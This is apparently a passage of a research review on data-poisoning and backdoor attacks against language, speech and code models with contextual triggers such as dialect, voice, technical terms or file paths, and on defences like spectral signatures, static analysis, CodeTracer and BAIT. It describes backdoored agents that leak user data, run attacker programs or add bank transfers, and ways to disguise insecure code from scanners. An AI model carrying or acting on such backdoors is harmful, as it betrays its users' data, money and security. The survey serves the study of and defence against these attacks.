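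BadStyle only partly resembles a context attack, because the attacker both supplies the model and writes the text that activates the backdoor. That text could be a support ticket to a company that uses the model to summarise its mail. Few customers write like the King James Bible, so almost nobody would accidentally activate a backdoor triggered by that style. Many genuine customers write in legal or informal English, so a backdoor triggered by either style would activate without a message from the attacker, but it would also activate for people the attacker never meant to reach.

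### Dialect and voice

A trigger can be a feature of how a person writes, such as their dialect. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) paired prompts in African American English with toxic replies based on racial stereotypes. They fine-tuned small Llama models on an ordinary instruction dataset mixed with these samples, with no contrast samples in standard English. The attacker controls only the data, and anyone who writes in the dialect activates the behaviour.

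The researchers also translated the test prompts into standard American English to separate the dialect from the content. The table shows average toxicity scores from an automatic classifier, with higher scores meaning more toxic text.

| Poisoned samples | Clean samples (approx.) | 1B model, African American English | 1B model, standard English | 3B model, African American English | 3B model, standard English |
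|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 0.8 |
| 200 | 4,000 | 23.8 | 11.5 | 35.1 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 15,000 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 16.6 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 15,000 | 4.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 15,000 | 66.1 | 7.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

The poisoned models were more toxic towards the dialect in every row, but the size of the effect varied erratically. In the larger model, 50 poisoned samples had a strong effect and 200 had almost none. The paper concludes that larger models are more vulnerable, but the last row contradicts this. The effect also extended to standard English, for which the smaller model's score rose from 0.3 to 11.5 with 200 poisoned samples among 4,000 clean ones. The poisoned models also answered racist requests that the clean models had refused, and used slurs that did not appear in the poisoned samples.

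One person's voice is a far narrower trigger than a dialect. In *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd et al., 2026), the attacker fine-tunes a speech model to behave differently when a particular person speaks. The target activates the backdoor by talking normally, whatever they say. The training data pairs recordings of the target with false transcripts and includes correctly transcribed speech from other people for contrast. Two minutes of real recordings and 18 minutes of speech from a voice-cloning program were enough.

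The main target was the actor Judi Dench. Whisper-medium, a transcription model from OpenAI, replaced her words with a fixed phrase in 90.2% of new recordings and did the same to 1.7% of recordings of other people. With four other actors as targets, the success rate ranged from 49.9% to 67.7%. A harder version of the attack, which reversed the meaning of the target's sentences by adding or removing a "not", worked on 35.0% of the recordings where this was possible.

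The researchers also trained Whisper to add a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to the end of Dench's transcripts. It did so for 93.2% of her recordings. They passed some of these transcripts to four well-known language models acting as banking agents in a simulated environment. The agents made the transfer in 47.9% to 82.3% of cases, depending on the model. The agents were unpoisoned, and the user's recording contained nothing unusual.

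### Agents in ordinary settings

An agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to search the web, read files or run commands. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) uses a combination of one to five technical terms from the user's field as the trigger. The attacker fine-tunes a model to respond to the trigger, using matching questions that lack the terms as contrast samples, and then publishes it. For example, when a user asks an assistant for people who stream video for help and mentions both the recording program OBS and the site Twitch, the assistant might look up what it has stored about the user and send the details to the attacker, disguised as a web search.

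Across three models and three fields, the agent leaked data in response to 94.3% to 98.8% of questions that contained all the terms. The terms are fixed strings, but people in the field already use them.

The same is true of the folder names in Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. Their trigger is any file path that includes the name of the AI company Anthropic, which would be common on that company's computers and rare elsewhere. When a request contains such a path, the agent downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can add documents to the pre-training data but has no influence on later training. The researchers trained models with up to 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned.

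Most poisoning attacks show the model examples of the behaviour. The team tried this with imitation conversations, but also tried documents that only stated the rule, such as a fictional note about a software update. After training on the imitation conversations, the finished 4-billion-parameter agent produced the target behaviour at least once in 32 tries for only 3.2% of prompts, compared with 92.7% after training on the documents that stated the rule. The researchers suggest that the model had learned the rule as a fact, which later training did not correct.

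An attack@32 of 92.7% implies that at least about 8% of individual outputs contained the command, and possibly far more. The backdoor worked equally well on paths that never appeared in the poisoned data, so the model had learned the general pattern. The success rate also rose steeply with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Code models and Virtual Prompt Injection had shown no consistent trend with size.

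The poison amounted to about 500,000 documents, judging by the 2,500 in a much lower dose. The researchers tested lower doses only with a rare string as the trigger, so the minimum number of documents needed with the file path as the trigger is unknown.

### How much depends on controlling the training

Only three of the attacks work purely through data.

| Trigger | What the attacker controls | Contrast samples | Who activates it |
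|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of a question | Fine-tuning data | No | Anyone who asks about it |
| Factual claim | The whole training process | Yes | Anyone who submits a text with the claim |
| Coding style | The whole training process | Yes | Developers who use the formatter |
| Writing style | The model or its hidden instructions | Yes | The attacker, through a submitted text |
| Dialect | Fine-tuning data | No | Anyone who writes in it |
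| Voice | The whole training process | Yes | The target, by speaking |
| Technical terms | The whole training process | Yes | Users who ask about the field |
| File path | Pre-training data | No | Users with such a path |

The coding-style attack depended on controlling the order of training. When Tran and colleagues mixed the poisoned samples with the ordinary styled code and trained on everything at once, the model behaved almost like the original. An attacker who plants files in someone else's training data cannot prevent this mixing. BadStyle added a term to the loss function that rewarded the model for producing the target and penalised it for doing so on clean inputs. This term raised success by about 30% on average, so training on the poisoned samples without it was much less reliable.

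The other attacks depended less on special training. Ordinary fine-tuning on the altered transcripts made Whisper respond to Dench's voice 84.9% of the time, about as often as the two-stage method in the same comparison. The two-stage method's main advantages were that it was more accurate on other speech and reversed the meaning of sentences far more often. Song and colleagues still reversed 82.2% of the fake-news labels after leaving out the stage that groups similar claims, though they kept the extra output layer. An attack through data alone might work for a voice or a claim, but the attacker would also need to get enough altered samples into the training set.

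### What survives later training

The file-path backdoor went through the most realistic test. After pre-training, Hu and colleagues trained the agent on clean example answers, then on human preferences between answers, and finally on automatically graded command-line tasks. Attack@32 was low before these stages because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. Clean training taught it that format, which made the backdoor usable. Attack@32 was 92.0% after the examples, 91.3% after the preferences and 92.7% after the graded tasks.

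Tran and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller poisoned code model on 8,000 secure scripts without the trigger style. The rate of vulnerable code stayed at about 98% for CWE-20 and fell from 72.4% to 60.2% for SQL injection. For command injection, the rate fell from 90.7% to 82.3% with the style but rose from 22.3% to 41.6% without it, so the extra training mostly made the vulnerable output less dependent on the style. Harmless code in a range of popular styles also weakened the attack only slightly.

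Voice backdoors were much more fragile in Whisper. Clean speech from other people reduced attack success rates for the two actors in this test from 55.4% and 66.4% to at most 2.3%. In Qwen2.5-Omni, a language model that accepts audio, the result depended on the data.

| Clean speech used for fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | Dev Patel | Naomi Watts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 50.9% |
| Recordings from an unrelated collection | 19.2% | 45.7% |
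| Other speakers from the same collection | 2.8% | 30.2% |
| The same collection, including the target | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Training on correctly transcribed speech from the target removed the backdoor completely, because that speech contradicts the poison. A developer who does not know the trigger can include such data only by luck. This is more likely when the trigger is a common context, since later training data will probably contain it. The experiments on subjects and dialects did not test this, because the researchers planted the poison in the final stage of training.

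### Broad and narrow contexts

A broad context reaches more people, so more of them may notice the attack. Song and colleagues measured both sides of this trade-off by comparing their attack with simpler ones, which were triggered when a text contained one, two or three of the common nouns most typical of the target texts. In the table, success is the share of target texts with a reversed label, and accuracy is measured on all other texts.

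| Trigger | Fake news: success | Fake news: accuracy | Political party: success | Political party: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | – | 97.0% | – | 86.7% |
| One noun | 95.5% | 87.0% | 75.5% | 81.1% |
| Two nouns | 80.5% | 95.4% | 50.3% | 86.4% |
| Three nouns | 69.7% | 96.5% | 18.9% | 86.4% |
| Claim | 88.5% | 96.3% | 83.7% | 86.6% |

A single noun used as the trigger caught nearly all the fake-news targets, but it also appeared in so many other texts that overall accuracy fell by ten percentage points, a loss any routine test would reveal. A three-noun trigger was almost impossible to notice but missed many of the intended targets. Using the claim as the trigger did better on both counts because it depends on a text's meaning instead of its vocabulary.

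Zhang and Pei report better results with a narrower trigger in one model, but their tests leave out users who write only some of the trigger terms. Going from one technical term to five lowered accidental activation from 1.2% to 0.1% and raised success in the streaming field from 94.3% to 97.9%. Every question in the success test contained all the terms. A real user is much less likely to write five particular words than one, and the success rate does not count users who leave one out. The test for accidental activation used general questions, few of which would mention streaming software. Questions with only some of the terms would have been a harder test.

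A narrow trigger also needs a much lower rate of accidental activation to stay on target. Suppose a share $q$ of all inputs belongs to the intended context, and the backdoor activates at a rate $a$ inside it and $f$ outside it. The share of activations that affect the wrong inputs is then

$$\frac{(1-q)f}{qa+(1-q)f}.$$

For Dench's voice in Whisper-medium, $a$ was 90.2% and $f$ was 1.7%. If 1% of the recordings sent to a transcription service were hers, about 65% of the activations would affect somebody else. The estimate is rough, because the 1.7% comes from only 80 recordings per run, and the model made no such errors on three other speech collections. The file-path backdoor came closer to what an attacker would need, because it did not activate on a standard set of command-line requests. Paths with another company's name would be a more demanding test.

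Averages can also hide errors on the inputs most similar to the target. Krčo and colleagues tested the speakers whose voices were closest to each actor's. For Naomi Watts, Whisper-medium wrongly activated on 10.9% of these speakers' recordings, compared with 0.8% in the standard test. For Dench, the 3-billion-parameter audio version of Qwen activated on 3.8% of other people's recordings from the collection used in training. On recordings from a different collection, the rate was 26.1%, with large differences between runs. A developer who tested only on the first collection would have missed most of these errors.

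## Finding poisoned samples in the training data

The simplest defence against poisoning is to find the poisoned samples before training and delete them. In a classic attack, the marker makes them easier to find, because a rare string that appears in several files next to the same odd output is suspicious. The clues in a context attack are less direct. The poisoned files still contain the target, some may be copies of each other, and a model trained on them may represent them unusually.

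Poisoned files are so rare that most of the files flagged by even an accurate filter are clean. Suppose a fine-tuning set has 160 poisoned files and 79,840 clean ones, and a filter catches all the poisoned files but also flags 1% of the clean ones. It then flags 958 files, and one in six is poisoned. A developer who only wants a safe model can delete them all and lose 1% of the clean files. But the developer learns much less about whether anybody attacked the dataset, because the filter would have flagged about 800 files without an attack.

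### Copies of the same file

Attackers often include several copies of the same poisoned sample. In the standard test by Aghakhani and colleagues, the 160 poisoned files were copies of ten originals, so removing exact duplicates, a routine step in preparing training data, would have left about ten. The copies in TrojanPuzzle differ by a few words, so only a filter that also removes near-duplicates would catch them. But experiments by Cotroneo and colleagues and by Rubel and colleagues showed that attacks can work without copies.

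A poisoned file also resembles the public file that the attacker altered. If both are in the collection, comparing them shows that they differ in a single security-relevant call. Deduplication tends to remove this clue because it keeps only one file of each pair, possibly the poisoned one.

### Activation clustering

Activation clustering uses a model trained on the suspect data to sort that data. An activation is the number that one unit of a neural network produces for a given input.

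1. The defender trains a model on the suspect data.
2. The defender runs every training sample through the model and records the activations of its last hidden layer as a list of numbers.
3. A standard statistical method compresses these lists to a few dimensions, which makes the next step less sensitive to noise.
4. A clustering algorithm divides the samples into two groups with similar activations.
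5. The defender treats one group as poisoned and removes it.

The method assumes that a poisoned model produces the same output for two different reasons. A BadNets network labels a real speed-limit sign correctly because of what is printed on it, and gives a stop sign the same label because of a sticker. The activations differ, so the images should form two groups. In a context attack, by contrast, a poisoned Flask file and its clean original are identical up to the call and only the output differs, so the model's representations of the code before the call should not differ.

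The fourth step also produces two groups when the data contains no poison, so a defender who trusts the result will throw away a large share of a clean dataset.

### Spectral signatures

The spectral signatures method starts from similar lists of numbers but gives each sample a score instead of assigning it to a group. Write $R(x_i)$ for the model's representation of sample $x_i$ and $\bar R$ for the average over all samples. The defender subtracts the average from each representation and finds the direction $v$ in which the results vary most. (In the language of linear algebra, $v$ is the top singular vector of the matrix whose rows are these differences.) The score of a sample is its squared distance from the average along that direction,

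$$\tau_i=\bigl((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\bigr)^2,$$

and the defender removes the samples with the highest scores.

This works if the poison is what stretches the data along $v$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoning rate and $\Delta$ the difference between the average poisoned and the average clean representation. The poison then adds

$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$$

to the variance in the direction of $\Delta$. To stand out, this term has to be comparable with $\sigma^2$, the variance of clean samples in the direction where they naturally differ most. At a poisoning rate of 20%, the two are equal when the averages are 2.5 standard deviations apart. At 0.2%, the averages have to be about 22 standard deviations apart. Code also varies naturally in many ways, and a version of the method for code therefore uses several leading directions instead of one.

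Activation clustering and spectral signatures can both fail even when the poison has a visible trigger. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested them on an image classifier. With a trigger in 1.5% of the training images, the poisoned network correctly labelled 86.6% of clean test images but only 19.9% of those with the trigger. Accuracy on images with the trigger was 19.7% after activation clustering and 31.0% after spectral signatures, so most of the backdoor survived. Against another attack, in which the poisoned images kept their correct labels, spectral signatures raised this accuracy from 41.9% to 85.6%.

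### A test without triggers

*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tests both methods on poison without a trigger. It uses the attack of Cotroneo and colleagues, which pairs unchanged English descriptions with insecure code. Improta extended their dataset to 1,610 pairs and trained three small models on 1,200 samples, with 0% to 20% of them poisoned. Cotroneo and colleagues had also attacked two of these models, CodeBERT and CodeT5+. The third, AST-T5, is about as large as CodeT5+ and was designed to account for the grammatical structure of code.

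The study also covered static analysis, in which a program checks code for known insecure patterns without running it. Improta used Semgrep's free scanner, which needs no trained model and can work on short fragments.

In the table, precision ($P$) is the share of flagged samples that are poisoned, and recall ($R$) is the share of poisoned samples that the method flags. F1 combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$. The last row gives the scores of a detector that flags every sample, as a baseline.

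| Method | Precision, 5% poison | Recall, 5% poison | F1, 5% poison | Precision, 20% poison | Recall, 20% poison | F1, 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures, CodeBERT | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Spectral signatures, CodeT5+ | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Spectral signatures, AST-T5 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Static analysis | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
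| Flagging every sample | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

Spectral signatures achieved a best F1 of 0.34, about the same as flagging every sample. On CodeBERT at a 5% poisoning rate, the method did no better than picking samples at random. At 20%, it did much worse than random, so it must have given the poisoned samples lower outlier scores than the clean ones.

Activation clustering reached an F1 of at most 0.34 on CodeT5+ and 0.40 on AST-T5, both with 20% poison. Its results depended heavily on the compression and clustering algorithms, and a developer cannot know in advance which combination to trust. On clean data, one combination wrongly flagged about 1% of the samples and another about 61%.

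Spectral signatures may have failed partly because Improta applied them to the encoder, the half of the model that reads the English description. The attack does not change the descriptions, and the insecure code passes only through the other half. Any signal in the encoder would have to come from what the descriptions are about or from indirect effects of training.

The study also did not test the same poison with a trigger, so it cannot show how much of the failure is due to the missing trigger. Other evidence suggests that low doses of poison are hard to detect with or without one. In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on CodeGen with 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones. Although most of the attacks used a fixed comment as an explicit trigger, a standard clustering algorithm missed 67% to 91% of the poisoned Flask files.

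Static analysis was clearly the best of Improta's three methods. Semgrep found 35 of 60 poisoned samples at the 5% dose and 149 of 240 at the 20% dose, so its recall stayed at around 60%. Its precision rose at the higher dose mainly because there was more poison to find. Semgrep also flagged 91 of the 1,200 samples in the unpoisoned dataset. At that rate, it would flag about 6,000 clean files in a fine-tuning set of 80,000. Ordinary code would probably cause fewer false alarms, because it has fewer security-sensitive passages than this dataset.

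False alarms fell from 91 to 38 as the poison increased to 20%, a much steeper drop than in the number of clean samples. This is probably because the poisoned samples replaced secure solutions to the same tasks, and Semgrep also flags some of those secure solutions. If so, deleting everything it flags would remove some of the secure examples that counteract the poison, while leaving about 40% of the poison in the data.

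A filter can also learn from known poisoned samples. Ghannoum and Ghafari (2025), in *Poisoned Source Code Detection in Code Models*, trained a classifier on poisoned code from four attacks, which rename variables or insert code that has no effect. It was 93.5% accurate on attacks it had seen. When the researchers left each attack in turn out of the training data, accuracy on the omitted attack was above 92% for three attacks but only 60.9% for the fourth. A context attack needs neither odd names nor useless code, so it would differ even more from the classifier's training data.

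### Can anyone tell poison from natural data?

Better statistics might improve these scores, but Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no method can detect backdoors in general. Their argument has three premises.

1. The detector has only the dataset to go on. It has no independent knowledge of what natural data looks like or of how the attack works.
2. The pattern an attacker plants could also occur naturally, with the same effect on the model.
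3. A detector gives the same answer for two identical datasets, whatever their history.

If an attacker made one of two identical datasets and the other arose naturally, a detector will be wrong about one of them. Avoiding this error requires an assumption about the data or the attack.

For the second premise, Khaddaj and colleagues offer two examples from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In the first, they added computer-generated hats to some of the training pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged. The classifier then tended to label pictures of other things "cat" when they added a hat. A picture of a cat in a hat is unusual but correctly labelled, so it isn't obvious that a detector should flag it. In the second, they left the training data unchanged. Adding a small tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", just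 as a planted trigger would.

The third premise holds by definition, and it has a weaker form for datasets that are similar but not identical. Let $d$ be the total variation distance between natural and attacked datasets, which is the largest possible difference between the probabilities that the two give to the same event. Every detector then satisfies

$$\text{detection rate}-\text{false alarm rate}\le d.$$

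If $d$ is 0.1, a detector that catches 60% of attacks also raises an alarm for at least 50% of natural datasets.

The conclusion does not apply to existing defences because they reject the first premise. Khaddaj and colleagues group these defences by what they assume. Activation clustering and spectral signatures assume that poisoned samples are separable from clean ones in the model's internal representations. Other methods assume that the trigger is small or has a certain shape, so they don't help when there is no explicit trigger. A third group assumes that poisoned samples do not improve a model's performance on clean data. A poisoned Flask file probably does improve it, because most of the file is good Flask code. The last group assumes that a model does not need any feature found in only a few samples. These methods can guarantee protection against a small number of poisoned samples,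 but the model also loses rare features that it needs.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption of their own, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let $g(k)$ be the model's average score on examples with a certain feature after training on exactly $k$ other examples that have it. The strength of the feature is then

$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k),$$

the effect of adding one more. To estimate such effects, the researchers trained 100,000 small image classifiers on random parts of the data. Removing the 10% of images that their algorithm found most suspicious raised accuracy on marked images from 19.9% to 85.1% in the test where spectral signatures had reached 31.0%.

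Repeating this with a language model would take far too much compute, and the assumption doesn't fit a context attack well. The feature would be "this file renders a Flask page", which is also true of some clean files. Because those files counteract the poison, the feature could look weak even if the attack works.

### Insecure code without a known attacker

Code is quite different from pictures of hats, and for code the second premise would require a model to write less secure code in certain contexts without anyone having planned it. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a possible case. Researchers at this security company gave 50 coding tasks to DeepSeek-R1, an open model with 671 billion parameters that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released in January 2025. They changed only the system prompt's description of who the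 code was for, and used a language model to score how vulnerable the answers were.

Without any such description, 19% of the answers were vulnerable. The share was 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentions of the Uyghurs or of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code, although none of these details were relevant to the tasks.

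The Tibet figure is weak evidence by itself. The researchers tried 121 versions of the system prompt and collected 250 answers for each, so 27.2% corresponds to 68 answers. If the 19% also comes from 250 answers, the difference is about 20 answers, and chance alone would probably produce a few differences of that size among 121 versions. The stronger evidence for a real effect is that results for several politically sensitive subjects differed in the same direction. The scoring model agreed with a human reviewer on 91% of a sample of 85 answers, and random scoring errors would tend to hide a difference rather than create one.

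CrowdStrike does not know the cause but considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training on the Chinese government's political positions may have linked these subjects with negative traits, which unintentionally affected the code. If so, the second premise also holds for code, and a pattern that looks like an implicit contextual trigger can arise by accident. But because the cause is unknown, an attacker cannot be ruled out. The effect is also much smaller than that of a successful context attack, and the tests covered the finished model, not its training samples.

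A clearer example is the tutorial code for accepting connections on all network interfaces. Even the unpoisoned models of Yan and colleagues often wrote it, and the researchers knew that the fine-tuning data for these models contained no poison. An attacker who wanted models to write this code would have to publish files that look just like those tutorials.

### Recognising the target

A defender can delete an insecure call without knowing who wrote it or why, because the call is harmful whether it was planted or occurred naturally. The indistinguishability argument concerns the difference between planted and natural patterns. Its first premise is false for code, because the defender can use catalogues of known weaknesses as outside knowledge.

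A developer can sometimes also delete every instance of an insecure call and lose almost no training data. Public code hardly ever contains the direct Jinja2 call, for example. Aghakhani and colleagues used a Semgrep rule for this call to find every poisoned file in the version of their attack that does not disguise the target. Other versions disguise it to evade such scanners. In tests by Gao and colleagues, the scanner CodeQL missed 53% of the Flask files with an undisguised target and all the files in four of the disguised attacks.

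Language models can recognise insecure code by what it does rather than how it is written. To measure this, Yan and colleagues built a benchmark of 300 vulnerable samples covering 15 weaknesses. GPT-4 had rewritten half of the samples to evade static analysis and the other half to evade both static analysis and GPT-4 itself. The researchers asked three models either to list up to three weaknesses in a sample or to say whether it had a particular one.

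| Model | Static analysis disguise, open question | Static analysis disguise, weakness named | GPT-4 disguise, open question | GPT-4 disguise, weakness named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 36.0% | 67.3% | 12.0% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 94.7% | 100% | 94.7% | 98.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.3% | 99.3% | 88.7% | 100% |

GPT-4's 12% is low because the samples were written to deceive it. The results for the newer models are more informative, but the averages hide some gaps. When asked the open question, GPT-5 mini recognised only four of the ten Flask samples disguised against static analysis. GPT-5.4 found all ten of those, but only three of the ten that exposed a service on all network interfaces. Both models found all of these samples when the question named the weakness. A defender should therefore ask about specific weaknesses, although each additional one raises the cost.

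The benchmark contains no safe code, so it does not measure false alarms, which would make up most of the results in a real training set. High scores on short samples also may not carry over to whole files. Gao and colleagues report that detection with a language model missed 62% to 89% of the poisoned Flask files in their tests, including 77% of those with an undisguised target.

Attackers can use newer models too. Yan and colleagues repeated the disguising procedure with GPT-5 and produced a six-line version of the insecure Flask code. They asked three models to report only confirmed vulnerabilities in it. GPT-5.6-sol reported none. Its reasoning shows that it understood what the code did but did not consider this a confirmed vulnerability. GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini each reported the wrong vulnerability.

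The researchers count all three answers as failures. A filter that deleted any file with a reported vulnerability would still have removed this one if it had used either of the smaller models. GPT-5.6-sol had understood the code, so asking it about the specific weakness might have been enough to reveal it. This single example is weak evidence of how often such a disguise would work. Defenders also have an advantage in timing, because they can scan the same file again with every new model, while an attacker has to choose the disguise when publishing the file.

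Biased opinions are much harder to recognise than insecure code, because there is no list of wrong opinions to check them against. Each of the slanted answers about Joe Biden that Yan, Yadav and colleagues planted could have come from an honest critic. Only their number is suspicious, and to notice it, a defender has to think of checking answers about Biden and decide what mix of opinions would be fair. Clean data doesn't provide a neutral standard either, since the unpoisoned chatbot was already positive about Biden in most of its answers. The indistinguishability argument therefore still mostly holds for attacks of this kind.

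### Tracing a bad completion to its source

Once a user reports an insecure suggestion, the defender has an example of the target and can search the training data for its source. Gao and colleagues' system, CodeTracer, does this in three stages.

1. A language model reads the user's code and the bad suggestion. It writes a structured description, called a fingerprint, of the weakness, how the code produces it and what variants might look like.
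2. A second, smaller model turns the insecure snippet and every function in the training files into lists of numbers. CodeTracer keeps the 500 files that contain the function most similar to the snippet.
3. The language model compares each of these files with the fingerprint and decides whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour.

The researchers tested CodeTracer on eight attacks and three weaknesses, usually with 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones. It missed at most 3% of the poisoned files. Removing the files it flagged reduced the attacks' success rates from between 17% and 89% to at most 3%. Each search took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33. With 8 million clean files, CodeTracer still missed no more than 2% of the poisoned ones.

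The last stage is essential. When the researchers replaced it with clustering based on the similarity scores, CodeTracer missed 40% to 85% of the poisoned Flask files. They also tested CodeTracer against two attacks designed to defeat it, one aimed at the similarity search and one at the language model, and it missed at most 5% of the poisoned files.

CodeTracer also flagged between 25 and 72 clean files per test, so in the attacks with 20 poisoned files, more than half of the flagged files were clean. These false positives are a serious problem for a developer who wants to accuse someone of poisoning the data, but they hardly matter to one who wants to repair a model and can spare a few dozen files.

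The poisoned files in these tests had explicit triggers, so the results do not directly cover context attacks. The method should also work on those attacks, because it starts from the insecure code and doesn't use the trigger. It would probably also flag insecure code that honest programmers had written. Going by the collection of Aghakhani and colleagues, a fine-tuning set of 80,000 files would include about 65 natural uses of the path traversal target, and CodeTracer can't distinguish these from planted ones. A search that keeps 500 files also can't find all the poison in an attack with more than 500 poisoned files unless the developer raises the limit.

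CodeTracer depends on honest reports. Someone could mislead the search by inventing a bad completion, so Gao and colleagues recommend that a person check reports first. A more basic problem is that users have to notice the insecure code, and most programmers in Yan and colleagues' laboratory study accepted it without checking it properly.

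## Scanning a trained model when there is no trigger to find

A company that downloads a finished code model, or pays to use one over the internet, can't search the training data for poisoned files, so it can only examine the model. Trigger inversion, the usual search for an input that sets off hidden behaviour, is little use when nobody has inserted a trigger. The alternative is target inversion, which searches for the hidden output without needing to know what sets it off.

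### Why trigger inversion has nothing to recover

Trigger inversion works well for classifiers, which have only a few possible outputs. For each label, the defender looks for a short string that makes the classifier give that label to nearly every clean input. If such a string exists, the model may have a backdoor.

A defender scanning a language model doesn't know the target, and there are far too many possible targets to try. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) calculate that there are 32,000⁷, or about 3 × 10³¹, possible seven-token targets for Llama 2. They also planted a backdoor in this model and used four optimisation methods to search for the trigger and the target together. After 1,000 steps, the loss was still about 4.5 for every method, while the true trigger and target would have given 0.1.

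Context attacks pose a more basic problem for trigger inversion, which searches for a string that turns safe outputs into the target. If the defender's clean prompts are Flask functions, a poisoned model may produce the target with no added string, leaving the search nothing to find. If the prompts are about other tasks, the search might find something like Flask's import line. But that line would make any model write Flask code, so finding it would not be evidence of poisoning.

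*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) describes a similar problem with film reviews. The word "magnificent" pushes a model towards the answer "positive", but this is correct behaviour, not a backdoor. The paper therefore excludes words naturally associated with the suspected target. This rule would probably also exclude an implicit contextual trigger, because the typical words of a programming task are naturally associated with the code that completes it.

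Newer methods also depend on a trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) gets a model to reproduce memorised poisoned samples, then searches them for the trigger. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) notes that this method assumes a single fixed trigger phrase. In a context attack, the reproduced samples might still reveal the insecure call, but a defender would have to look for the call instead of a trigger.

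### The first token of the target

Write the target as a sequence of tokens $a_1,\dots,a_m$. The probability that a model produces it for a prompt $x$ is

$$P(a_1\mid x)\times P(a_2,\dots,a_m\mid x,a_1).$$

An attack needs both factors to be reasonably large, but a defender can supply the first token and test only the second. If the model then completes the same harmful output for many different prompts, it has probably learned that output as a unit.

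Shen and colleagues prove a lower bound for this effect in models with an explicit trigger. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoning rate, $\alpha$ the average probability of the whole target when the trigger is present, $\beta$ the corresponding probability for ordinary answers, and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. After the first $t-1$ tokens of the target, the average probability of the next one is at least about

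$$\frac{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m}+(1-\varepsilon)\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}},$$

whether or not the prompt contains the trigger. For a ten-token target, a poisoning rate of 1%, $\alpha=0.8$ and $\beta=0.15$, the bound is at least 0.78 at every position.

The second term in the denominator stands for ordinary answers that begin like the target. It is tiny here because the proof assumes that the target hardly ever occurs outside the poisoned samples. That assumption is reasonable for a strange sentence but not for code. The insecure Flask code begins with `with`, and so does a lot of harmless code. If 5% of clean completions began this way and 1% of the samples were poisoned, only about 17% of completions beginning with `with` would be poisoned.

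Choosing the right prompts largely solves this problem. In the earlier rough count, about 27% of the Flask examples were insecure. If only 1% of the safe ones continue with `with` where the page is about to be rendered, about 97% of the Flask examples that do so would be poisoned. The calculation involves no trigger, so it applies equally to a context attack.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues also found that backdoored models produce their targets with unusually high and steady confidence, which they call "sequence lock".

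### BAIT and the Q-Score

The scanner BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible start of a target. It needs the model's output probabilities but not its parameters.

1. BAIT adds a candidate token to the end of each of 20 clean prompts and averages the model's probabilities for the next token.
2. It measures how widely these probabilities are spread. If one token clearly leads, BAIT adds it to the sequence. If the probabilities are spread over many tokens, it gives up on the candidate.
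3. In between, it takes the five likeliest tokens and looks one step ahead. It keeps the one that leads to the most confident next prediction.
4. It repeats this for up to 20 tokens and then scores the sequence.

The score, called the Q-Score, is the average confidence with which the model predicts the sequence $\hat a$:

$$Q(\hat a)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\mathbb{E}_{x}\bigl[P(\hat a_t\mid x,\hat a_1,\dots,\hat a_{t-1})\bigr],$$

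where $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over the clean prompts. BAIT reports a backdoor if the best sequence scores above 0.9.

The look-ahead in the third step corrects for the small number of prompts. In one poisoned model, the target was a sentence beginning "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the model gave "are" an average probability of 0.26 across the 20 prompts and "have" 0.17. Always choosing the most likely token led to a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer, with a Q-Score of 0.37. But the most likely token after "are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" after "have" had 0.99, so BAIT chose "have" and found the target.

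Shen and colleagues compared BAIT with five trigger-inversion methods on 122 models. They scored each method on how well it ranked backdoored models above clean ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. BAIT averaged 0.98, and the other methods averaged 0.61. BAIT also recovered the exact target, a command that deletes a database, from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that the researchers had poisoned through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

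These attacks all had explicit triggers, and nearly all had a fixed target. Wen and colleagues have since reported that BAIT missed backdoors activated by input length. In *bi-GRPO* (2025), it also missed a backdoor whose harmful answers varied with the request.

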